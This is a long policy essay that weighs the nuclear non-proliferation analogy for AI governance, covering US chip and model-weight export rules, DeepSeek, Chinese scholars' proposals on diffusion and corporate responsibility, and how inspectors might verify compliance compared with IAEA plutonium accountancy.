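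Treating the model as infrastructure doesn't settle how to handle misuse either. One could argue that the police should deal with a poisoner and leave the model alone, just as nobody blames the electricity company when a poisoner uses a hotplate. That is reasonable while the model adds little to what a library offers. It becomes less reasonable as models improve, because a model, unlike a hotplate, can explain why an attempt failed.

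Horowitz and Kahn take such fears seriously, but wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether the danger was real or hypothetical. They add that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also make it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. The comparison seems weak to me in the case of a poisoner, because a doctorate takes years and teachers may notice a student's alarming interests, while a model can help many strangers at once. Their point about evidence is stronger, but it concerns the models of mid-2025 and needs rechecking for each new generation.

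A student and a poisoner may want some of the same information, but hardly any student needs complete instructions for producing a nerve agent and releasing it in a crowd. Such help is a little like weapons-grade uranium, because few people have a legitimate need for it and it could do enormous harm. The nuclear analogy fits this one capability better than it fits AI as a whole.

Controlling AI as a whole has already proved difficult. Zhu recounts that the US Commerce Department sought public comments on a plan to add AI technologies one by one to an export-control list. American industry objected strongly. In September 2021 a senior official at the department refused a request from Congress to produce the list, which was by then three years late.

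A rule about capabilities would begin with a test. Chemists might give people a safe version of a hazardous task and measure how much better they do with the model than without it. Depending on the result, the developer would have to block certain answers, check who the users are or, in the worst case, not release the model. Lu and colleagues, from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and Peking University, list three principles of technical safety: testing for dangerous capabilities, effective oversight, and making a model's decisions understandable. They see the tests as a way to identify risks and then reduce them.

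Su and Jia prefer to control AI's components rather than its final form, which seems backwards in the case of the poisoner. Restricting chips or data would burden every chemistry student, while a rule about nerve agents would inconvenience very few people. Their idea of shared ignorance is a better objection, because testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Tests are also less reliable than measurements of uranium, because a model may fail a task when asked one way and complete it when asked another.

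Capability rules would not help much with ordinary military AI. A drone that picks out a tank relies on much the same ability as a car that picks out a cyclist, and no government is going to ban that ability, so the rules have to cover how it is used. Zhu and colleagues recommend agreements about particular situations, such as an AI weapon attacking troops near a dam and causing the dam to collapse on the civilians below. They prefer this to a general ban on autonomous weapons, partly because there is no widely accepted definition of such weapons and a hasty ban could hold back civilian AI. They note that landmines were easier to ban because everyone knew what the ban covered.

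## Diffusion: how fast and how far the technology spreads

A developer can withhold a dangerous capability only until other people have it. How soon that happens is central to the Chinese argument against nuclear-style control. Non-proliferation has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons partly because most countries would need years to build one. If AI capabilities reach everybody within months, similar controls would greatly damage trade and research without preventing much.

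### Nuclear power, solar power and AI

Su and Jia take their main comparison from Denis Hayes, the environmental campaigner who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes argued that nuclear power needs firm central control because it would do irreparable harm if it spread freely, while solar power suits looser management by its users. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power. They say that nuclear technology came mainly from secret, tightly controlled laboratories, whereas AI researchers rely on open code and open collaboration. They add that AI has to spread before it is worth much. They conclude that a strong international system against proliferation doesn't suit AI, and warn that strict controls could widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

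They also report the opposite view. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants limits on the open release of frontier AI because he thinks its power makes it comparable to nuclear technology.

Bengio classifies AI by the harm it could do, while Su and Jia classify it by how it spreads. Hayes's argument, as Su and Jia report it, is closer to Bengio's. He wanted central control of nuclear power because of the harm it could do, whereas solar power doesn't need such control because rooftop panels don't endanger the neighbours. His contrast doesn't help with a technology that spreads as easily as solar panels and is as harmful as plutonium. Such a technology would need to be controlled but would be hard to control, which is roughly the problem that people who fear AI think they are facing.

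Solar power also depends on concentrated manufacturing. Almost anyone can put up a panel, but most panels are made in China, and few countries could replace that supply quickly. AI is similar, because using a finished model is far easier than making one. Su and Jia's claim that AI has a relatively low technical threshold is true of using models but much less true of building frontier models.

### Copying a model and making one

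The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, explained the difference between a model's architecture and its weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers first design the architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The output is meaningless at first, so they train the model on large quantities of data, while an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to work out, so a rival or a thief would mostly want the weights.

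Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it without the developer's knowledge, and adapt it with a little extra training (fine-tuning). Copying costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Closed models can spread in the same way if someone steals their weights. BIS was more worried about stolen weights than about smuggled chips because a thief can send copies anywhere in the world at once.

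Training a frontier model from scratch takes large clusters of advanced chips. In early 2025, BIS expected the leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. Su and Jia note that computing power was not a bottleneck for AI until large language models made it one. They cite this as an example of how unpredictable AI's requirements are, which is fair, since a new method could remove the bottleneck again. But as long as the bottleneck lasts, it counts against their claim that the technology is too easy to acquire.

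The bottleneck also loosens with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the observation that a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more people find the capability worth acquiring, including some the authorities would rather not have it. The study's model is stylised, so it is better evidence about the direction of change than about its speed.

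If Sytsma is right, controls on an AI capability mostly delay its spread, and how useful the delay is depends on the danger. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but not for laboratories to develop and stockpile a vaccine. The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed model matters for the same reason, because withholding or guarding a closed model achieves very little once an equally capable open one appears.

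### The American framework

Su and Jia's test case is the rule usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, in which BIS gave this account. BIS issued it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes it as the most comprehensive attempt so far by the United States to use its dominance in chips and cloud services to regulate global access to AI computing power.

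The framework would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that divided countries into three groups. Companies from eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Most other countries received an allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027, and data centres there could obtain more by accepting security requirements. BIS kept its strict chip rules for China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

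Su and Jia are partly wrong to say that the framework put China, Russia and North Korea under a complete embargo on high-end chips, model weights and cloud services. The chip restrictions on China date from October 2022, before the framework. BIS also added no restrictions on using even the most advanced models through applications or programming interfaces, which let customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. The main new restriction for China was the control on weights, which the law firm Steptoe describes as the first of its kind. Su and Jia's claim that the framework divided the world into camps is better supported. BIS chose the favoured countries partly because it expected firms there to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies.

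The control on weights was also narrower than the framework's name suggests. It applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted all open-weight models, however capable, judging that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was openly available. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, released a stronger open model.

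BIS also concentrated on the frontier because it expected increasingly powerful models to keep coming from foreign sources, which it thought would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective. The officials who wrote the rule had therefore already accepted much of Su and Jia's argument against it. They still thought it worthwhile to temporarily restrict who could obtain a few of the most capable models, partly so that people could study each generation's risks and prepare for them before its weights spread.

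### What DeepSeek's success proves

The framework was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

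The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress's audit office decided in May 2026 that the blanket order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the framework effective 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this also removed the control on model weights.

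The controls on chips survived, but BIS loosened some and tightened others. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The stricter November rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS imposed new licence requirements on sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it feared that chips would be diverted.

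The US government has given up controlling model weights while extending its controls on chips. This fits Su and Jia's view that finished models are hard to contain. But it is not evidence that weight controls fail in practice, because officials dropped them before trying them out and gave economic and diplomatic reasons for doing so.

Su and Jia rely more heavily on DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. They write that, historically, countries under technological blockade have developed domestic substitutes faster, and they call DeepSeek a typical case. They concede that DeepSeek may not prove that China has broken through the American blockade, but they think the company's open-source approach in itself makes the blockade ineffective and shows how much room there is for international cooperation on AI.

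The dates are a problem for this argument, because DeepSeek published the models that made it famous in December 2024 and January 2025, months before anyone would have had to comply with the framework. Its success is therefore evidence only about the earlier controls on chips. Those controls did not stop a Chinese company from producing a very good model, which counts against them. However, DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so it is an odd example of domestic substitution. It also had a staff of skilled engineers that most countries would struggle to assemble. Its success alone can't show whether the controls slowed it down, because that depends on what it would have built with as many chips as it wanted.

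Su and Jia's separate point about open release concerns technology spreading from China, whereas the American controls are meant to keep technology from reaching it. DeepSeek released a Chinese model to the rest of the world, including Americans. Its release shows that a government can't keep a model from people once a developer elsewhere has given it away, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants non-proliferation of finished models. But downloading the model doesn't give people the means to train its successor, just as importing a reactor doesn't give a country the ability to design one.

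Su and Jia set a high standard when they say that export controls cannot control AI completely, since nuclear controls did not meet it either. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs, but most people who study the subject still think the controls were worth having, because without them there might have been many more nuclear powers. A fair test of AI controls would measure how many actors obtain a dangerous capability, how long the controls delay them, and what everybody else loses in the meantime.

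Another reason DeepSeek is weak evidence for unstoppable diffusion is that the company chose to publish its weights and could have kept them private. Published weights are easy to copy, but the supply of new models to copy depends on the choices of a fairly small number of developers.

### Chinese proposals to slow diffusion

Two scholars at Tsinghua's CISS want to influence those choices. In March 2026 CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"; CISS, 2026), six short chapters by different authors. It followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The contributors are mainly concerned with terrorists and criminals, which gives some of them a different view of diffusion from Su and Jia, who write mainly about states.

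Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, thinks the debate over open and closed models is too simple. She accepts that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, that its developer can't see what they do with it, and that open models spread too fast for rules to keep up. Closed models are easier to protect, but they can still be misused, and they may concentrate power in a few large companies. In her view, the danger comes from the fast, uncontrolled spread of certain high-risk capabilities, not from openness itself.

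One of Xiao's examples supports this better than she points out. She describes a RAND study from December 2025 in which researchers questioned three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All three gave fairly accurate technical guidance, so being closed had not made a model safe. (Guidance in a conversation is still a long way from success in a laboratory, and Xiao says elsewhere in the chapter that evidence of actual misuse is at an early stage.) But OpenAI and Anthropic can still add safeguards to their models or withdraw them, while Meta can't recall the copies already downloaded.

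Xiao would have developers ask which capabilities they can safely publish, rather than whether a model should be open. General reasoning and programming help could be open to all. Developers would restrict models that had shown an ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an advanced ability to deceive. They would test for misuse with outside experts before publishing any weights. They could then release a model in stages, first to researchers, then to a limited group of users, and later more widely. They could also withhold the weights until safety research was complete.

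A file of weights can't be divided by capability, so a developer who finds a dangerous capability has to remove it reliably before publication or withhold the whole model. As general models improve, more of them are likely to fail the tests, and Xiao's support for openness would then apply mainly to weaker models. Staged release is also of limited use once the weights are published, because publication can't be reversed. Its main benefit is to gain time, which BIS also hoped to do by controlling closed weights. Xiao is stricter on open models than BIS was, because she would withhold some of them and BIS exempted them all.

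Sun Chenghao, an associate research fellow at CISS in Beijing, goes further and proposes multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment. He says existing controls mostly serve to win a technological competition, but he thinks they also help somewhat to keep capable models away from unidentified users. His example is the American framework, which Su and Jia treat as a relic of the Cold War. However, Sun gives the rule's threshold as 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the actual figure of 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 10²⁷ operations would have fallen below his threshold, but the actual rule would have required a licence for it unless an open model had overtaken it.

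The framework is also a poor fit for the danger Sun describes. Terrorists are unlikely to train a frontier model, and as Xiao observes, they only need to adapt an existing one. They would most obviously choose an open-weight model, which BIS did not control. Sun separately proposes that governments hold their own open-source developers to continuing duties of supervision, and that countries agree on common safety standards through bodies such as the OECD. He also wants cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models, because a group without chips can rent them. These checks are practical, but continuing supervision is harder to imagine when the developer doesn't know who has the model.

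| | BIS framework | Xiao | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences, with exceptions for partners | No proposal | Multilateral export controls |
| Closed models | Licences to export weights above the threshold | Centralised safeguards, with a warning about monopoly | Multilateral export controls on highly capable models |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Tests first, then staged release; some held back | Continuing duties for developers and common standards |
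| Use online | No new limits through applications or programming interfaces | Limits on access for high-risk uses | Background checks on cloud customers who train large models |

### Non-proliferation under another name?

Sun's proposal largely resembles nuclear export controls. Suppliers would agree to withhold models and equipment from certain buyers, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with reactors and centrifuges. The controls would be "multilateral," which matters because China would then presumably help make the rules as a supplier, rather than only being restricted by them as a buyer. But Sun doesn't say which countries the suppliers should refuse. Elsewhere in the chapter he asks others not to simply label the countries of the global South unsafe, yet controls meant to close gaps in loosely regulated countries would tend to restrict some of them.

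Xiao's scheme shares the NPT's aim of preventing proliferation, but it would classify capabilities instead of countries and give no government a privileged status. It might still produce haves and have-nots in practice, since the companies that withhold a dangerous capability would keep it themselves.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, says in his chapter that AI spreads much faster than any earlier strategic technology and that limits on quantities or materials cannot contain it. He still calls for a multilateral "non-proliferation" system, but uses the term to mean rules against the most dangerous uses. Such rules are easier to reconcile with open models, because people could have the technology and still be forbidden to misuse it. However, they lack the control over materials that made nuclear non-proliferation effective against terrorists, who ignore prohibitions but cannot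 make a bomb without the material. In the same collection, Qi Haotian argues against broad restrictions on the spread of capabilities and favors putting more effort into regulators, technical safeguards and help for developing countries.

Su and Jia are closer to Sun than their criticism of the framework suggests. They want to control the components that allow AI to spread, and they say AI governance has to cover integrated circuits, the component that BIS has controlled most persistently. If they would accept chip controls under some arrangement, much of their disagreement with Washington is about who chooses the permitted buyers and whether China is one of them.

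## Private developers and the role of states

Governments can decide who may buy advanced chips, but companies decide what to train on them and whether to publish the resulting models. By contrast, governments created the first nuclear programmes and later licensed companies to generate power. Private firms took part early on (DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project), but they followed government orders and did not own the plutonium. Companies that build frontier AI choose their own projects, raise their own money and own their models.

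Private developers complicate the nuclear analogy, because companies don't sign treaties. Su and Jia object that people who compare the present with the Cold War think only of the two great powers and ignore everyone else. In AI, that means leaving out companies, which are important actors.

### Whom a treaty binds

The NPT's obligations fall on states. The safeguards required by Article III cover activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, regardless of who owns the material. The government signs the safeguards agreement and must make sure that plant owners let inspectors in. If material goes missing, the IAEA takes the matter up with the government, even if a private firm lost it.

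In his chapter of the CISS collection, Zheng Lefeng says that the NPT mainly binds states, but that export controls, nuclear security conventions and duties to look after nuclear material have made each government answerable for the laboratories, companies and individuals on its territory. He doubts that the same approach would work for AI, because so much of it is in civilian hands and a non-state group could easily evade government supervision.

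Zheng combines two difficulties here, private ownership and easy copying, but private ownership is the smaller obstacle to a treaty. A government that knows about a dangerous model and has the legal authority can give orders to the company that holds it, but not to a criminal abroad who has downloaded a copy.

### Companies in military AI

In *策略与力量* (roughly, "Strategy and power"), an article in the journal 战略决策研究, Zhang Luyao and Lu Chuanying (2024) examine what technology companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Palantir do for armed forces. These companies sell to armies but are not traditional arms manufacturers. At the time, Zhang was a doctoral student at Fudan University and Lu was at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

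A traditional contractor, in their account, depends on government orders and builds what the military asks for, and its job largely ends on delivery. The newer companies have more say over what they develop. They keep their civilian customers, adapt civilian products for military use and take what they learn back to the civilian market. They also stay involved during wars. Palantir supplied Ukraine with software for analysing intelligence, and its chief executive travelled there to meet President Zelensky and announce an agreement with his government.

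Zhang and Lu conclude that such companies have their own commercial and moral aims and may not follow their government's strategy. They cite a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on American companies that had supported Washington's policy on Ukraine. Some of them, including Apple and Microsoft, might be less willing to follow Washington in a dispute with China because they depend on the Chinese market. Zhang and Lu add that no international rules authorised or restrained what Microsoft and SpaceX did in recent wars. This is slightly overstated, since American export law covers military technology that a company supplies abroad. However, no treaty sets out when a government is responsible for a company that joins another country's war.

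The role of companies also varies a good deal by country. Zhang and Lu compare the United States and France, where newer companies take part at every stage, with Russia and Israel, where the defence ministry and established arms manufacturers lead. Russia has few commercial developers and ranked 52nd of 62 countries for commercial AI in an index they cite. Israel ranked third, but its armed forces rely on their established suppliers and on a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. In Russia, a treaty on military AI would therefore deal with much the same kinds of organisation as a nuclear treaty does. The objection about private developers applies mainly to the United States, and to other countries to the extent that they resemble it.

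Zhang and Lu also think that companies can act as a moral restraint. They blame Israel's unrestrained use of AI in Gaza partly on the absence of companies that might have made the government reflect. This conflicts with their own evidence that Google and Amazon were among Israel's suppliers. Companies also change their positions on military work too quickly for their restraint to be a good basis for arms control. Zhang and Lu recount that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, after its employees protested in 2018. Four years later, Google shared a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024.

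### Power and responsibility

Li Yan, who directs the institute for science, technology and cyber security at CICIR, writes that technology companies now help to govern AI, and that some have powers that used to belong only to states. The claim appears in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a periodical from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University. Li's source is a 2023 article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who headed an AI company.

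The powers Li has in mind seem to be mostly powers to make rules. Li mentions companies' safety commitments, ethical reviews and standards for testing models, and says there are more than fifty AI governance initiatives, pledges and voluntary codes worldwide. A testing standard works much like a law if the whole industry follows it. But a company can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient, and Li concedes that much of what people have agreed about AI exists only on paper. American companies may have more of this influence than others. In the same journal issue as Zhang and Lu's article, Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao found that the private sector was more active and forceful in AI governance in the United States than in the European Union.

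Li Yan's most concrete example is a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In 2026 the department put Anthropic on a restricted list on national security grounds. According to Li, it did so because the company would not provide its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance.

This is weaker evidence of corporate power than it may appear, because the department was a customer, and refusing a sale is much easier than disobeying a law. But the nuclear model assumes that governments will restrain companies, and it does not account for a company that wants tighter limits than its government does, as this one did. A treaty between governments would give such a company no formal say.

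Li recommends that companies take "primary responsibility" for building safety into their products, while governments still make the rules and protect the public. The phrase resembles 主体责任, a standard term in Chinese regulation, which means that a company must police its own products and answer to the regulator for them.

Writing in the CISS collection after moving to Tongji University, Lu Chuanying is less sure that anyone can say who is responsible. He observes that terrorists and criminals who misuse AI often combine an open-source model with commercial platforms, anonymous online communities and the black market. Suppose a gang takes a published model, pays a stranger to remove its safeguards, and runs it on rented computers to defraud pensioners. The developer can blame the stranger, and the computers' owner can say it never saw what the customer was doing. Lu thinks regulators cannot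 resolve such cases in time, so punishment loses much of its power to deter, and the victims' governments and international institutions are left to pay for the damage.

He also wants to stop treating every non-state actor as an outside threat. Those willing to cooperate could help write and test the standards, with duties that depend on their abilities and the risks they pose. The distinction is useful because the meaning of "non-state actor" shifts in this debate. Li Qiang, in another chapter of the collection, defines the term to include companies, universities and charities as well as terrorists, and then writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. But he goes on to describe the safety work of Alibaba and Tencent with approval, so he can't mean to include them.

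### How Chinese law reaches developers

A chapter by Li Qiang, director of the Institute of Military Law at China University of Political Science and Law, usefully shows that governments can regulate private developers. China has no single AI law. It regulates AI through laws on cybersecurity, personal data, data security and biosecurity, and through more detailed rules under them on matters such as generative AI services. A 2025 amendment brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law, and another measure from that year requires visible or hidden labels on AI-generated content.

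The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces many of these rules, partly through campaigns against particular abuses. Users report a problem, the platform checks it, and the company and the authorities deal with it together. Li Qiang writes that, in response, Tencent made it harder for apps to get onto its platform, Alibaba's Tongyi set up controls on its training data, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had one team attack its systems while another defended them. Industry bodies add their own standards and pledges. In July 2025, eighteen companies that had responded to a set of voluntary safety commitments disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they tested models and handled emergencies.

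These examples come largely from the regulator and the companies, and Li Qiang gives no independent evidence that the measures reduced misuse. He also mixes measures that China has taken with ones it could take. Still, the chapter makes it hard to argue that private ownership keeps a government from regulating AI developers, at least in China. If a government can make a company label its pictures, it can presumably also make the company report a large training run.

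Most of the rules Li Qiang describes, however, cover content, personal data, identity checks and security incidents, which matter most once a product has users. The measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that developers keep for their own research. An IAEA-style agency would be particularly interested in those models, because the most dangerous capabilities may appear before a product exists. Li Qiang says that companies should restrict the deployment of high-risk models, but he does not say who would set the limits or whether foreign inspectors could check compliance.

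### Licensed reactors and licensed models

Governments have licensed private nuclear reactors for decades and have answered for them internationally, which is a good reply to the objection about private developers. Kansai Electric, for instance, is a listed company, and IAEA inspectors check its reactors because Japan accepted safeguards that cover them. In *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, Kamel (2024) recalls a US Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Peter Welch said that "you don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license". Welch wanted AI systems to be licensed too, with independent tests.

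The same is true outside nuclear power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including those of American and Chinese companies, which did not have to sign anything.

Private ownership does matter indirectly. Governments ran reactors themselves before they licensed anyone else to, and they had scientists who understood what could go wrong. Companies developed frontier AI, and they employ many of the people best able to judge a new model. A licensing authority would at first depend on the companies it supervised for expertise. Governments therefore have good reason to hire experts before issuing licences, but this dependence doesn't make licensing impossible.

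### One company in several countries

A harder case is a company that has its headquarters and engineers in one country, rents computers in another and publishes its model's weights worldwide. Sun Chenghao describes a similar problem in his chapter on terrorism. The supplier of an algorithm, the server, the terrorist and the intended audience are often in different countries, and each country's police have little power abroad. Li Qiang's principle that developers should obey the law of the country they are in gives little guidance when a developer operates in several countries.

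Until the company publishes its weights, a treaty could work fairly well. A rule like the NPT's, which covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control anywhere, would make the home government responsible for the company even when its computers were abroad. The host government could require the data centre to report large training runs and admit inspectors. In the nuclear field, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have shared this kind of work since the early 1970s by jointly supervising Urenco, a uranium enrichment company with plants in all three countries.

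The arrangement is weaker if the second country stays outside the treaty or ignores it. Zheng warns that "security arbitrage" (安全套利) undermines controls that only one or two countries apply. The home government could still forbid its company to train models in the second country, but it would have much less control over a company that also moved its headquarters and staff there.

Once the company has published the weights, its home government can still fine it, but neither government can do much about the copies. Urenco had a similar problem in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from one of its Dutch subcontractors to Pakistan and no treaty could recover them. But Pakistan still needed years of work and many imported parts to enrich uranium, whereas a downloaded model is ready to use. The important duties would therefore have to apply before release, while there is still only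 one company to license.

It would remain unclear who should pay if a stranger in a third country adapted the model and hurt people in a fourth. The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, from the 1960s, avoid the kind of confusion Lu describes by making a plant's operator liable for an accident, even if a supplier caused it. Victims don't have to work out who was at fault, and the operator must carry insurance. A similarly blunt rule for AI would be simple to apply, but few companies would publish weights if they had to pay for whatever strangers did with them. Governments that value open models would probably have to accept that no one will be liable for some harms.

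### Chinese and American companies

These Chinese authors give Chinese and American companies much the same duties. Li Yan assigns "primary responsibility" to technology companies in general, and the continuing duties Sun proposes for open-source developers would also apply to Chinese ones.

The scholars describe Chinese and foreign companies differently, however. Their examples of corporate power are foreign. Zhang and Lu discuss companies in four countries, none of them China, and the only AI developer in Li Yan's account of conflict with a government is American. Chinese companies appear mainly in Li Qiang's chapter, where they cooperate with regulators and never refuse them anything. This is partly because he set out to describe Chinese practice. Chinese companies may also behave differently, because they would find it harder to defy their government in public. It may also be easier to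 publish an article in China about an American company's quarrel with the Pentagon than about a Chinese company's dealings with the army. The articles don't provide enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

The contrast could matter in a negotiation. American officials could say, with some justification, that they do not control everything their companies do. Chinese officials would find it harder to make that claim after a breach, because the more closely a government says it supervises its developers, the less believable it is that one of them acted alone.

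## Verification: what inspectors could check

A government's assurance that it supervises its AI developers is more credible if outsiders can check it. The IAEA can check assurances about plutonium and uranium because taking some from a declared stock leaves less behind, and inspectors can measure what remains. These measurements are less precise than people tend to assume.

### Accounting for plutonium

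The IAEA calls its basic method nuclear material accountancy. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves a defined area, and at intervals measures what is physically there. The agency's term for the gap between the books and the measured stock is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If nobody took anything and every instrument was perfect, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium would be zero. But some plutonium sticks to pipes, some leaves in the waste, and instruments are imprecise. A gap therefore doesn't prove theft, and a small theft can go undetected if it falls within the normal error.

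The agency aims to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg). For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 1 percent of that fuel is plutonium, the plant would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. A measurement error of 1 percent, about what the IAEA expects at such plants, would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

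The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors want to catch 95 percent of diversions while raising a false alarm in only 5 percent of years without one, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the error, or some 260 kg. Inspectors can do better by drawing up the balance every month, when the plant has handled only 667 kg and a 1 percent error is under 7 kg. But someone could steal a little each month, and an instrument that always reads slightly high will be wrong in the same direction every time.

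This has caused trouble at real plants. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured about 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. Officials attributed the shortfall to causes such as waste and overestimates of the fuel's plutonium content, and nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen.

The IAEA therefore uses seals, cameras and inspectors alongside the accounts. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors needn't measure its contents again. A camera can show whether anyone moved a cask through a door that should have stayed shut. Inspectors may be present at a large reprocessing plant whenever it is running.

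These checks cover only the places the agency knows about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, was largely a response to that failure. Since then the agency has distinguished between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for undeclared activity that may not exist.

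### Copying a model

Now consider a company with a model of a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes. The whole file is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An engineer copies it one evening and takes the drive home. The company had one model in the morning and still has one, so the accounts balance perfectly. Accountancy detects theft by finding a shortage, and copying a file doesn't create one. (This example and the plutonium one are illustrations, and neither comes from the Chinese scholars.)

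More precise instruments would not help inspectors account for every copy of a model. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of a model file and confirm that it is the file the company declared, but the fingerprint doesn't show how many other copies exist. A little further training also changes the fingerprint, so a thief could easily disguise a stolen copy from anyone searching for an exact match.

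The seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards are easier to adapt to AI than the material accounts. A company could keep a model's weights on machines with no direct connection to the internet, limit how much data can leave the building, and let outsiders inspect those limits. A two-terabyte file is hard to smuggle out through a channel that permits a few gigabytes a day. But unlike with nuclear material, no annual stocktaking would reveal a breach that the guards missed.

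### Materials, algorithms and data

Su and Jia think work on nuclear weapons is easy to monitor because it requires scarce materials and complex facilities. Controls on AI, they say, would have to cover algorithms, data and integrated circuits, a list for which they cite a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. They add that nuclear technology was easier to contain than AI would be because the Cold War blocs were fairly separate, while today's economy is interconnected.

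They make nuclear monitoring sound easier than it is, as Iraq and Tokai show. A bigger problem with their argument is that inspectors don't have to count everything AI governance must cover. A bomb programme also needs physicists, designs, machine tools and conventional explosives, but the IAEA concentrates on plutonium and enriched uranium because no bomb works without one or the other. AI inspectors would likewise need to track just one input that developers can't do without, can't easily make in secret and can't copy.

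Inspectors could not check algorithms, which travel in published papers and in people's heads, or data, which anyone can copy. They might be able to check integrated circuits. Su and Jia list all three together and don't consider whether it matters that circuits are physical objects.

They make a better argument against inspection elsewhere in the article. They say that nobody fully understands what determines an AI system's performance, that developers adjust their models more by experience than from known causes and effects, and that none of several competing technical approaches is the best. Inspectors who learn exactly how much computation went into a model still have to guess what it can do, whereas if they find 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, they know roughly what its owner could do with it.

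### Software in weapons

The fullest Chinese discussion of inspection cited here concerns weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "How America's use of AI in its armaments affects strategic stability with China"), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) consider how the United States and China might reassure each other. Ding is an assistant research fellow at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang is an associate professor at Fudan University.

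Ding Yi and Jiang take part of their reasoning from a 2006 textbook by Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua and former head of the arms control division at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The Carnegie Endowment's *Li Bin* describes him as a physicist and an expert on nuclear disarmament. The textbook argues that governments arm in response to the threat they feel, which may be greater than the actual threat. Ding Yi and Jiang therefore see inspection as a way to calm exaggerated fears, whereas the IAEA's accountancy is meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Inspection meant to reassure may need less precision than that accountancy, but it must still give the other side something it can see.

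Ding Yi and Jiang give four reasons why inspectors would find little to see:

- Past inspections dealt mostly with hardware, such as nuclear materials, test sites and missile launchers. Military AI consists largely of software, which can sit unnoticed in ordinary computing facilities.
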